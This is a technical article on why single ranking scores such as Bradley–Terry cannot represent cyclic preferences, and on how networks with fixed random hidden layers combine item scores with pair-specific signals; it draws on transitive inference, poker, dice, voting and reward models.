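# Why a single ranking score cannot represent cyclic preferences, and how networks store cycles with a separate signal for each pair

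## Pairwise comparisons, rankings and cycles

A pairwise comparison records which of two items wins. The items may be chess players, job candidates or poker hands, and winning may mean beating an opponent, weighing more or pleasing a judge more. The results for all pairs make up a pairwise relation. People and machines often reduce this relation to a ranking score, such as a chess rating, which gives each item one number, and predict that the item with the higher number wins. This fails when the results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. A neural network can still learn the cycle if it responds to particular pairs as well as to single items. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) worked out how the two responses combine in a simple model of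 network learning, and when memorizing a cycle disrupts the ranking of the items around it.

### Orders and loops

Five items, A to E, form ten pairs. Without ties, each pair has one winner, and A > B means "A beats B". The relation is transitive if X > Y and Y > Z always imply X > Z. A transitive relation without ties puts the items in a single order, such as A > B > C > D > E. Any scores that decrease along that order, such as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, give the right winner in all ten pairs.

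Reversing one result so that D beats B creates a cycle, or intransitive loop (B > C > D > B), because B still beats C and C still beats D. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because B's score would have to be both higher and lower than D's. A still beats every other item, and E still loses to every other item.

Five items form ten pairs, and since either item in a pair can win, there are 1,024 possible relations among them. Only 120 of these are orders, and the other 904 contain at least one cycle. Assuming an order therefore rules out most of the relations, which lets people infer results they have not seen. Someone who knows that the items form an order needs only four results, A > B, B > C, C > D and D > E, to work out the remaining six.

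### Three learning tasks

Psychologists test that inference with a task called transitive inference. The subject learns which item wins in each neighbouring pair of a hidden order, and then chooses between items that were never paired in training. With *n* items there are *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs and (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 others, so seven items give 6 pairs for training and 15 for testing. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (Kay, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have observed the ability in primates, birds, rodents and insects, which suggests that it does not depend on highly specialised neural architecture.

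Three items are too few for a good test of transitive inference. In the order A > B > C, A always wins and C always loses, so a child who has learned only that A is "the tall one" answers A versus C correctly without relating either item to B. The review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023) describes how Peter Bryant and Thomas Trabasso avoided this problem by using five items and four training pairs. The key comparison is then B versus D. In *In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail a transitive inference task* (2023), researchers offered reef fish food on five kinds of plate. They expected the fish to prefer plate A to plate E from past rewards alone. Plates B and D had each been rewarded in one pairing and unrewarded in another, so only a fish with some representation of the whole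 order should prefer B.

Two further tasks bring in cycles. The table lists all three for the items A to E.

| Task | Trained results | Untrained pairs with an expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive inference | A > B, B > C, C > D, D > E | A > C, A > D, A > E, B > D, B > E, C > E |
| Transverse patterning | A > B, B > C, C > D, D > E, E > A | none |
| Transitive inference with exceptions | A > B, B > C, C > D, D > E, D > B | A > E |

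In transverse patterning, the trained pairs form one complete cycle, usually of three items. Leirer, Wienbruch and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal activity during the transverse patterning task declines with cognitive competence*, used coloured disks: blue is correct against yellow, yellow against red, and red against blue. Each disk is correct in one pair and wrong in another, so knowledge about single disks doesn't help, and the subject has to learn the correct choice for each pair. With three disks, every possible pair is trained. A longer cycle leaves some pairs untrained, but those pairs have no right answer. In a five-item cycle, one can argue from A > B > C that A beats C, and equally from C > D > E > A that C beats A.

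Cheng and Lippl introduced transitive inference with exceptions for cases between a clean order and a pure cycle. The task uses an ordered list plus one added result that contradicts the order. With five items and the exception D > B, the loop takes up the middle three items and leaves one on either side. Five items are too few to show everything the task can measure, and their standard case has nine. If these are numbered 1 to 9 from the top and item 6 beats item 4, then items 4, 5 and 6 form the loop, with items 1 to 3 in order above it and items 7 to 9 in order below.

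The 36 pairs in this list fall into four groups. Nine are training pairs: eight pairs of neighbours and the exception. Two pairs, 1 versus 3 and 7 versus 9, test within-section generalisation, which means correct inference on untrained pairs from the same side of the loop. Nine pairs, such as 3 versus 7, test cross-section generalisation, which means correct inference between items on opposite sides. The remaining sixteen pair a loop item with an outside item that it was never paired with in training, and Cheng and Lippl set no expected answer for them.

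Once transitivity has failed somewhere in a list, we can't be certain that it holds elsewhere, so logic doesn't determine the cross-section answers. But the trained results are still asymmetric across sections. A chain of them leads from item 3 down through the loop to item 7, and no chain leads back up. Inside the loop, chains run both ways. Cheng and Lippl describe their expectation as a heuristic that treats the loop as a local disturbance and keeps the order around it, and they used poker to test how well it works.

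### Labels and margins

To train a model on these tasks, Cheng and Lippl label each ordered pair +1 if the first item wins and −1 if the second wins. Each pair appears in the training set in both orders, so (D, B) with label +1 is accompanied by (B, D) with label −1. The model outputs a number for each pair, which is positive if it predicts that the first item wins and negative if it predicts that the second wins.

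The margin is this output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the model's answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. If the model returns 0.4 for (B, C), where the label is +1, the margin is 0.4. If it returns 0.3 for (B, D) in the list where D beats B, the label is −1 and the margin is −0.3. Swapping the two items changes the sign of the label. In Cheng and Lippl's model it also changes the sign of the output, so the margin stays the same, and one number per pair is enough to determine whether the model answers correctly in either order.

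*A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025) takes a larger margin to mean better performance, in accuracy or in reaction time, because real inputs vary a little from one occasion to the next. This variation will often push an output of 0.05 to the wrong side of zero, but will seldom do so to an output of 0.8. The theory assumes this link between a noiseless model and noisy learners and does not prove it.

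A positive margin on a trained pair shows that the model has memorised that result, but the model may still fail on pairs outside the training set, which test whether it has generalised. Kay and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which can hold one item in memory until the next arrives, on the six neighbouring pairs of a seven-item order. All the networks learned every training pair. When the researchers penalised large weights and high activity most heavily, all 200 networks of each type also got every new pair right. In the least constrained setting, with only the recurrent connections trained, just 65 of 200 did.

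Learners that do generalise on a clean order often do better on items that are far apart in the order than on items close together. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, only on neighbouring pairs. It performed above chance at every distance and did better as the distance grew. Stored scores would produce this pattern, because numbers that are far apart are harder to confuse.

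People can also compare two items without stored scores. Most readers know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, but if they hear that Leo is taller than Max, Max taller than Owen and Owen taller than Zoe, they may have to go link by link to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested 40 people in both situations. Accuracy rose with the distance between two items in a seven-item order that participants had learned earlier, but fell with distance for new items whose relations were on the screen. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal. Cheng and Lippl's theory concerns stored knowledge, which training builds up in a network's weights.

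### Where cycles occur

Poker hands can form cycles, and their odds can be calculated exactly. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards, five shared cards are dealt on the table, and the best five-card combination wins. In *The topology of poker*, Bartholdi and Mikhailov say that one hand beats another if, before any shared cards are visible, it has a more than 50% chance of winning against that hand alone. The jack and ten of clubs beat a pair of twos (54%), the pair of twos beats the king and two of clubs (63%), and the king and two of clubs beat the jack and ten (55%). When all three hands are in play, whether a player becomes the favourite or the underdog can depend on which opponent folds.

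The reasons are easier to see in another of Bartholdi and Mikhailov's examples. The ace and two of clubs beat the three and five of clubs 59.1% of the time because of the ace. The three and five beat a pair of twos 50.4% of the time because they can make a flush (five cards of one suit). The pair of twos beats the ace and two 62.0% of the time because it is already a pair. The 50.4% figure is close to even, but it has no sampling error because they counted the result over all 1,712,304 possible sets of shared cards for each match-up.

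Loops in poker can also be part of a larger order. A computer search by the same two mathematicians found a loop of three hands (a pair of sixes, queen-jack and jack-ten) in which every hand beats every member of a second loop (a pair of twos, ten-seven and six-four). Two pairs of aces rank above all six. The search was looking for intricate cases, so finding this one is little evidence of how common they are.

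Cheng and Lippl's check is more directly relevant to what a learner should expect. They computed the odds for all match-ups and sampled sets of nine hands whose results matched the nine training pairs of their standard task, including the loop. They then counted how often each hand beat each of the others. In most cases, the within-section and cross-section inferences matched the true favourite. The heuristic therefore holds on average in one real game, though not necessarily in every set of hands, and Cheng and Lippl note that other relations with cycles may have a different structure.

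Outside card games, cycles tend to appear when a comparison across several dimensions must produce a single winner. Among competing species with complementary strengths and weaknesses, A can crowd out B, B can crowd out C, and C can crowd out A. Ecologists have observed such cycles in several natural environments, and the cycles may help the species coexist. Certain sets of dice also form cycles.

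Majority voting can also produce a cycle, even with only three voters. Suppose we compare three flats, X, Y and Z, on price, size and location, with one vote for each criterion. Price ranks them X, Y, Z; size ranks them Y, Z, X; location ranks them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y on price and location, Y beats Z on price and size, and Z beats X on size and location. The majority vote creates this cycle even though each criterion gives a consistent ranking.

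### Why a learner needs both a rule and a memory

Relations like the one among poker hands are mostly ordered, with some exceptions. Cheng and Lippl give an example of the same pattern in vocabulary. Similar-sounding words in related languages often share a meaning, which makes new words easier to learn, but the German word "Gift" means poison. The rule still helps a learner guess many other words, but they need to treat "Gift" as an exception to avoid misreading it.

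The drawbacks of relying only on stored pairs or only on a ranking grow with the length of the list. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, and training on every pair of neighbours and one exception covers 100 of them. A learner that only stores pairs has no basis for answering the other 4,850, although the order settles most of them if the exception spans only a few places. A learner that only ranks items can answer all 4,950, but it will get at least one result in the loop wrong however long it trains. To answer untrained pairs and also get the exception right, a learner has to apply the order widely and limit the exception to the pair that breaks it.

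## Why one score per item cannot reproduce a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a ranking assigns them the scores *r*(A), *r*(B) and *r*(C). No choice of scores gives the right winner in all three pairs. One can prove this from the order of the scores alone or by adding up their differences.

### Two proofs

If the higher score wins, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is impossible. The first two results require *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C), but the third requires *r*(C) > *r*(A). The same argument ruled out the loop of B, C and D in the five-item list, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses it to rule out cycles in models that score a language model's answers. It works for a loop of any length, because following the inequalities all the way round would make the first item's score higher than itself. Equal scores can't produce a cycle either, because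 a tie has no winner under this rule.

The proof by sums takes the model's output for a pair to be the difference between the two scores. Around the loop, the outputs add up to

(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) + (*r*(B) − *r*(C)) + (*r*(C) − *r*(A)) = 0,

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The correct labels are +1, +1 and +1, which add up to 3. To get all three pairs right, the model would need three positive outputs, and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero.

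Since every label here is +1, the outputs are the margins, so the margins around the loop also sum to zero. Raising the margin on one pair therefore lowers the total margin on the others by the same amount. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 give margins of 1, 1 and −2. In a loop of 100 items, a ranking can get 99 pairs right, but the margin on the last pair is then negative and as large as the other 99 combined.

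### The Bradley–Terry model and the cycle-sum test

Many comparisons don't have the same result every time, so statisticians often model the probability that one item beats another. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which gives each item a score *r*. A beats B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. AI developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score a language model's answers to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

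The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their scores, *r*(A) − *r*(B), so the log-odds around any loop must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1 in every pair, so the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Because this sum isn't zero, no set of scores can produce these probabilities.

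The converse also holds. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs, a set of Bradley–Terry scores fits them exactly. The proof constructs the scores:

1. Pick one item and give it a score of 0.
2. For any other item, find a chain of compared pairs that leads from it to the starting item, and add up the log-odds along the chain. The total is the item's score.
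3. Check that the choice of chain makes no difference. Going out along one chain and back along another makes a loop (or several), and loops add up to zero, so both chains give the same total.

The result requires that chains of comparisons connect all the items and that no win probability is exactly 0 or 1, since a probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The scores are unique except that one can add the same constant to all of them.

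In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) express the condition as a ratio. Each item must have a positive number, and the odds that one item beats another must equal the first item's number divided by the second's. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that prices and exchange rates have the same relationship. If traders can exchange any good for any other, a consistent list of prices exists only if nobody can profit by trading one good for a second, the second for a third and the third back for the first. In the example with two-thirds win rates, the odds around the loop multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but consistent prices would require a product of 1.

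Data can fail this test without containing a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 in each pair, but under the Bradley–Terry model the odds for A against C would have to be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 69%. No scores match all three probabilities, although any scores that rank the items A, B, C pick the right favourite in every pair. The same is true of labels that record a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Jiang and colleagues note that the labels around three items sum to ±3 if the items form a cycle and ±1 if they form an order. Because the sum is never zero, no scores can fit the labels exactly, but scores can still rank the items correctly unless the wins form a loop.

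Replacing the logistic function with another curve does not solve the problem. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) covers all models in which the win probability is a symmetric, strictly increasing function of the score difference. In each of them, the item with the higher score wins more than half the time, so the proof from the order of the scores still applies.

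### How much a ranking leaves out

With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and a complete description of the results needs one number for each pair. One score per item gives only *n* − 1 independent numbers, because adding a constant to every score changes none of the differences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) explains that the remaining (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 dimensions describe cycles.

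| Items | Pairs | Dimensions for scores | Dimensions for cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

Scores cover a fraction 2/*n* of the dimensions, which is two thirds for three items and 2% for 100. This fraction measures what is possible, not how cyclic real data are. For example, the results of 100 chess players have 4,851 dimensions that no rating captures, but they could vary very little in those dimensions.

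A learner usually sees only some of the pairs. If chains of comparisons connect all the items, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of items, plus one. Transitive inference with nine items trains on eight pairs, which gives 8 − 9 + 1 = 0 loops, so scores can fit any set of labels on those pairs. In Cheng and Lippl's task, adding the exception makes nine pairs and one loop. The entire conflict between the training data and a ranking is that the labels around this loop don't sum to zero, as score differences would.

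### Splitting results into a ranking and a cycle

Most data with cycles also contain some order, and a method called combinatorial Hodge decomposition separates the two. Jiang and colleagues applied this method from geometry and topology to rankings. It works with any measure of how strongly one item beats another that changes sign when the items swap places, such as log-odds or point margins. Suppose A beats B by 5 points, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 2.

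| Pair | Result | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B over C | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C over A | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The results around the loop add up to 12. Dividing this equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic part of 4. The remainders, 1, 1 and −2, add up to zero, so they are differences between scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. When every pair has a result, each item's score is also the sum of its results against the others, divided by the number of items. For A, this gives (5 − 2)/3 = 1.

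The two parts are orthogonal, so multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives zero: 1 × 4 + 1 × 4 − 2 × 4 = 0. The squared results, which total 54, therefore split into 6 from the ranking part and 48 from the cyclic part. Orthogonality also means that no set of scores can fit the results with a smaller squared error than the ranking part does.

A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. If we keep the scores 1, 0 and −1 but reduce the cyclic part from 4 to 1, A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 1, which is an ordinary ranking. A and C tie when the cyclic part is 2, and C beats A when it is larger, which creates a cycle. Singh and Davidov therefore distinguish cyclicality, where the cyclic part isn't zero, from intransitivity, where the winners form a loop.

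The cyclic part can put the fitted scores in the wrong order even when it is too small to create a loop. In an example from Xing, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A is the favourite in both of its pairs, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, so averaging them gives A a score of (0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.27 and B a score of (2.0 − 0.4)/3 = 0.53.

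With more than three items, loops of three can combine into longer loops. The loop A > B > C > D > A is the sum of A > B > C > A and A > C > D > A, because the comparison between A and C appears in opposite directions and cancels out. This requires a result for A against C, or one for B against D, which would split the loop into A > B > D > A and B > C > D > B. If there are only these four items and nobody compared either pair, the loop of four contains no smaller loops, and Jiang and colleagues assign it to a third part, which they call harmonic. They use the distinction to judge how far to trust a ranking. A panel's votes might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost everyone prefers anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking would then reliably place the second group above the first, but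 its order within each group would be unreliable.

Xing measured the cyclic part in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which contain 43 independent loops. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, chance alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and the probability of a share as large as the real one was 0.008. The excess is small, since using a single score per model loses only 0.0034 bits per vote. Counting ties as half a win for each side raises the probability to 0.06, which makes the excess less certain. Pooling votes from different people and questions can itself create a cyclic part, so these results don't show that any one voter has cyclic preferences.

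### What training does to the scores

A learning algorithm doesn't stop because an exact fit is impossible. It finds the scores with the smallest error, and for a pure cycle these are all equal. Take the scores *s*, 0 and −*s* for A, B and C. The outputs around the loop are *s*, *s* and −2*s*, and the target is 1 each time, so the squared error is

(*s* − 1)² + (*s* − 1)² + (−2*s* − 1)² = 3 + 6*s*².

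The error is smallest at *s* = 0, where it is 3. At *s* = 0.5 the ranking gets two of the three pairs right, but the error rises to 4.5 because the one wrong pair contributes 4. Training on each pair in both orders doubles the error but doesn't change the best *s*.

The same holds for a cycle of any length and for any scores. If the outputs are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ, the squared error is the sum of their squares, minus twice their sum, plus *n*. The outputs sum to zero, so the error is *n* plus the sum of their squares, which is smallest when all the scores are equal. Cheng and Lippl found these equal scores in networks that can only rank, including for items that form a loop inside a longer list.

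Training with the logistic loss, the standard way to fit a Bradley–Terry model, gives the same result. The loss on each pair is log(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the preferred item's score minus the other item's score. Because this curve bends upwards and the score differences around a cycle add up to zero, the average loss is lowest when every difference is zero. The model then predicts 50% for every pair in the cycle. For three items, the total loss is 3 log 2, or 2.08, compared with 2.75 for scores of 1, 0 and −1.

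An algorithm that minimised the number of wrongly predicted winners would give the three items different scores and get two of the three pairs right. Jiang and colleagues discuss this approach, known as Kemeny optimization, which becomes computationally intractable for long lists. For a pure three-item cycle, it has three equally good answers: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

The best fit gives all items the same score only if every pair in the loop counts equally. If the pair A and B appears twice as often as each of the other two, the least-squares outputs are 0.4 for A over B, −0.2 for B over C and −0.2 for C over A. The model then gets the frequent pair right and the other two wrong, whereas a ranking can get two of the three right.

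This limit appears in trained reward models. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four sets of preference data in which criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness form a cycle. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these sets from a two-billion-parameter language model reached accuracies of 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, where guessing gives 50%. A model that represents each answer by several numbers reached 100% on all four. Even when scores are almost equal, a single-score model still predicts a winner for every pair, and in a three-item cycle it gets either one or two pairs right. Its accuracy on data consisting entirely of such cycles must therefore be between 33% and 67%.

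More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimated win rates more accurate. Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In a loop where each item beats the next two thirds of the time, the closest model gives every item the same score. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, which differs from the true win rates by 0.08 bits per comparison whether the model is trained on a thousand comparisons or a million.

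Adding layers to the scoring network doesn't help either. A network that scores one item at a time still gives three numbers for three items, and the proofs cover every possible set of three numbers. Dong and colleagues show that a richer description of the items can even expose a cycle that a simpler one hides. In their example, answers 1 and 3 share a feature that answer 2 lacks. A network that receives only this feature has to give answers 1 and 3 the same score. If it also receives a second feature, it can distinguish all three answers, but the preferences among them then form a cycle, which its scores can't reproduce.

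The excess loss is the sum of the loss from failing to distinguish items and the loss from fitting one score per item to cyclic preferences. In experiments on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as the description became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The lowest achievable total can't rise with more detail, since a more detailed description still allows all the scores that a simpler one did. Any measured rise must therefore come from the way the scores were estimated. But the loss due to the cycle remains at every level of detail that reveals the cycle.

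### Where the limit ends

The proofs rely on two assumptions: each item has one fixed number, and the higher number wins. Cycles become possible if either assumption fails.

One fixed number per item can reproduce a cycle if the comparison rule changes. For example, A can have the code 0, B the code 1 and C the code 2. The new rule subtracts the first item's code from the second's and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. The first item wins if the remainder is 1, and the second wins if it is 2. The difference is 1 for both A against B and B against C, so the remainder is 1 each time. For C against A, the difference is 0 − 2 = −2, which is one more than −3, so the remainder is again 1. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

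This is arithmetic modulo 3, which works like a clock face with three positions, where each item beats the next one around. The result still depends only on the difference between two numbers, but it doesn't keep rising as the difference grows, so the proof from order no longer applies. The codes also no longer rank the items, because no position on a clock face is the highest. A network that only adds up a separate contribution from each item can't compute the remainder, so it would need another step that processes the two items together.

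The other way to produce a cycle is to replace each item's fixed number with a random one. Take three dice with three equally likely faces: A has 1, 5 and 9, B has 2, 6 and 7, and C has 3, 4 and 8. Each player rolls one die and the higher number wins. B beats A in five of the nine outcomes, C beats B in five, and A beats C in five. The dice form a cycle even though each averages 5. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, trace this example to the mathematicians Moon and Moser.

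The effect was discovered before the dice were, and *Intransitive Dice* (2013) credits the discovery to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. Lebedev (2024) explains in *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* that their practical example was the strength of iron bars from three factories. In paired tests, bars from the first factory could break more often than bars from the second, the second more often than the third, and the third more often than the first.

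Adding randomness to the scores isn't enough to produce a cycle. If every item has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, the item with the higher score is still more likely to win. One common type of noise gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model. To form a cycle, the items need distributions with different shapes, as the dice have.

The strength of such a cycle is also limited. Each time all three items draw numbers, the numbers fall in some order, so at most two of the three results in the cycle can hold at once. The three win probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/3. In the example of the three flats, a single random choice of price, size or location ranks all three. This reaches the limit because each flat beats the next on two of the three criteria.

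If the items draw their numbers independently, the limit is lower. Trybuła showed that the smallest of the three probabilities can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Lebedev gives three variables that reach it:

- X is 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise.
- Y is always 2.
- Z is 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise.

Y beats X with probability *p*, and Z beats Y with probability *p*. X beats Z unless X is 1 and Z is 3, so X beats Z with probability 1 − *p*². The three probabilities are equal when *p*² + *p* = 1, which gives *p* ≈ 0.618.

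Longer cycles can be somewhat stronger. According to Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, the limit is 2/3 for four independent variables and approaches 3/4 as the cycle grows. A set of four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron reaches the 2/3 limit. All of these limits are well below the certainty of rock, paper, scissors. If a learner drew an independent random score for each of those three options, it would get at least one pair wrong in 38% or more of that pair's comparisons, however well it chose the distributions.

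## How a network combines item scores with a signal for each pair

Cheng and Lippl studied a simple network that responds to pairs as well as to single items. It has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weights from this layer to the output. Its prediction for a pair is the difference between the two items' ranking scores, plus a separate number if the pair was in the training set.

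### The network

Each item has a code with a single 1. With three items, A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). The network receives the codes of both items side by side, so the pair (A, B) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the pair (B, A) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). All the codes are equally similar to one another, so the network can learn about the items only from the results.

Each hidden unit has two random weights for each item, one for when the item is first in the pair and one for when it is second. The unit adds the two weights that apply to the current pair and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

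The ReLU lets a unit respond to a combination of items. Suppose a unit's weights are 1 for A and −1 for B in the first position, and 1 for C and −1 for D in the second. The sum is 2 for (A, C), 0 for (A, D) and (B, C), and −2 for (B, D). The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so of the four pairs, the unit responds only to (A, C). Adding separate contributions from the two items couldn't produce this pattern, because the responses to (A, C) and (B, D) would then have the same total as the responses to (A, D) and (B, C). Here the totals are 2 and 0.

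The output *f* is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity. Training chooses the readout weights *w* that minimise

Σ(*f* − *y*)² + (1/*c*) Σ*w*²,

where *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and the first sum runs over all training pairs in both orders. Statisticians call this method ridge regression. The second term penalises large weights, and a smaller *c* makes the penalty stronger. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the method picks the smallest weights that fit every label exactly. In their 2025 paper, Cheng and Lippl point out that gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, converges to the same weights without an explicit penalty.

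Most networks also train their hidden layers, but treating those layers as fixed can still be a good approximation. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) explains that training may change each weight in a very wide network so little that the network stays close to a linear approximation around its random starting point. The network then behaves like a fixed representation with a trained readout. Cheng and Lippl expect the same approximation to be useful for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because it often changes the weights very little. Networks that substantially change their hidden representation can behave differently.

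### Similarity between pairs

The predictions depend on the hidden layer only through a measure of similarity called a kernel. To compute the kernel for two pairs, one multiplies each hidden unit's responses to them and adds up the products. Readout weights that had no effect on the trained pairs would increase the penalty without reducing the error. The best weights are therefore a combination of the hidden responses to the trained pairs, and the prediction for any pair *x* is

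*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

Each trained pair *x*ᵢ contributes its similarity to *x*, multiplied by a coefficient *a*ᵢ that the network learns.

In an infinitely wide random layer, this similarity depends only on how much the two inputs overlap. Since all the item codes are equally different, the kernel takes just three values:

- κ_s for identical pairs, such as (A, B) and (A, B)
- κ_o for pairs that share one item in the same position, such as (A, B) and (A, C)
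- κ_d for distinct pairs, such as (A, B) and (C, D)

Two pairs share an item only if it appears in the same position in both. The pair (A, B) therefore shares no item with (B, C) or with its own reverse, (B, A). The network learns from the labels that swapping the items swaps which position wins.

The similarities take three values because the input stacks the two items' codes. If the input were the difference between the codes instead, two inputs could have an overlap of 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and (A, B) would have an overlap of −2 with (B, A). In a layer of finite width, the similarities vary randomly around the three values.

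For ReLU units, *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) gives a kernel proportional to sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The angle is 0° for identical pairs, 60° for overlapping pairs and 90° for distinct pairs. If κ_s is set to 1, then κ_o is 0.609 and κ_d is 0.318. Even distinct pairs have some similarity, because many random units respond to both.

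### The conjunctivity factor

One number summarises how strongly the hidden layer represents combinations of items. Cheng and Lippl define the conjunctivity factor as

α = 1 − 2(κ_o − κ_d)/(κ_s − κ_d).

The formula subtracts κ_d as a baseline because even pairs with no shared items have that much similarity. In a purely additive representation, sharing one item gives half the extra similarity of sharing both, so the fraction is 1/2 and α is 0. In a purely conjunctive representation, sharing one item gives none, so the fraction is 0 and α is 1. For the ReLU layer, the fraction is 0.291/0.682 = 0.426, which gives α = 0.147.

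The formulas in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels* also cover step units, which are either on or off, and units that square the ReLU's output.

| Hidden units | κ_s | κ_o | κ_d | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.609 | 0.318 | 0.147 |
| Squared ReLU | 1 | 0.471 | 0.167 | 0.269 |
| Step | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Cheng and Lippl give a typical range for α of about 0 to 0.3 in networks with one hidden layer. Additional random layers raise α. Applying the ReLU formula repeatedly gives 0.249 for two layers and 0.325 for three. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved that the representation becomes purely conjunctive as the number of random ReLU layers grows without limit. They also found that in image networks trained on pairs of handwritten digits, the representation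 was more conjunctive when the digits were closer together.

Cheng and Lippl also constructed a simpler code with exactly the same similarities. It has one unit for each first item, one for each second item, one for each ordered pair and one that is always on. Each input activates four units. For example, (A, B) activates the units for "A first", "B second" and "A then B", plus the one that is always on.

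Let the activity be *a* for an item unit, *p* for a pair unit and *q* for the constant. Identical pairs share all four active units, overlapping pairs share one item unit and the constant, and distinct pairs share only the constant. This gives three equations:

- κ_s = 2*a*² + *p*² + *q*²
- κ_o = *a*² + *q*²
- κ_d = *q*²

Their solution is *q*² = κ_d, *a*² = κ_o − κ_d and *p*² = (κ_s − κ_d) − 2(κ_o − κ_d). Dividing *p*² by κ_s − κ_d gives the conjunctivity factor α, which is therefore the pair unit's share of the squared activity, excluding the constant. Each of the two item units has a share of (1 − α)/2. In a ReLU layer, the pair unit's share is about 15% and each item unit's share is about 43%.

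Ridge regression makes the same predictions from both codes because they have the same kernel. The four-part code describes the combined effect of the random units in the real hidden layer. These units usually respond to many pairs, and the layer doesn't need any unit that responds to only one.

### Scores and pair signals

A readout from the four-part code adds one number for the first item, one for the second item, one for the pair and a constant. The training set contains every pair in both orders with opposite labels, which simplifies this sum. Suppose we take the best readout, exchange the roles of the two positions and reverse every sign. The new readout fits the data equally well and has the same penalty. Since ridge regression has only one best solution, the two readouts must be identical. An item therefore contributes the same amount in either position, but with opposite signs, and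 the constant contributes zero. The output for items *j* and *k* is

*f*(*j*, *k*) = *r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*) + *t*(*j*, *k*).

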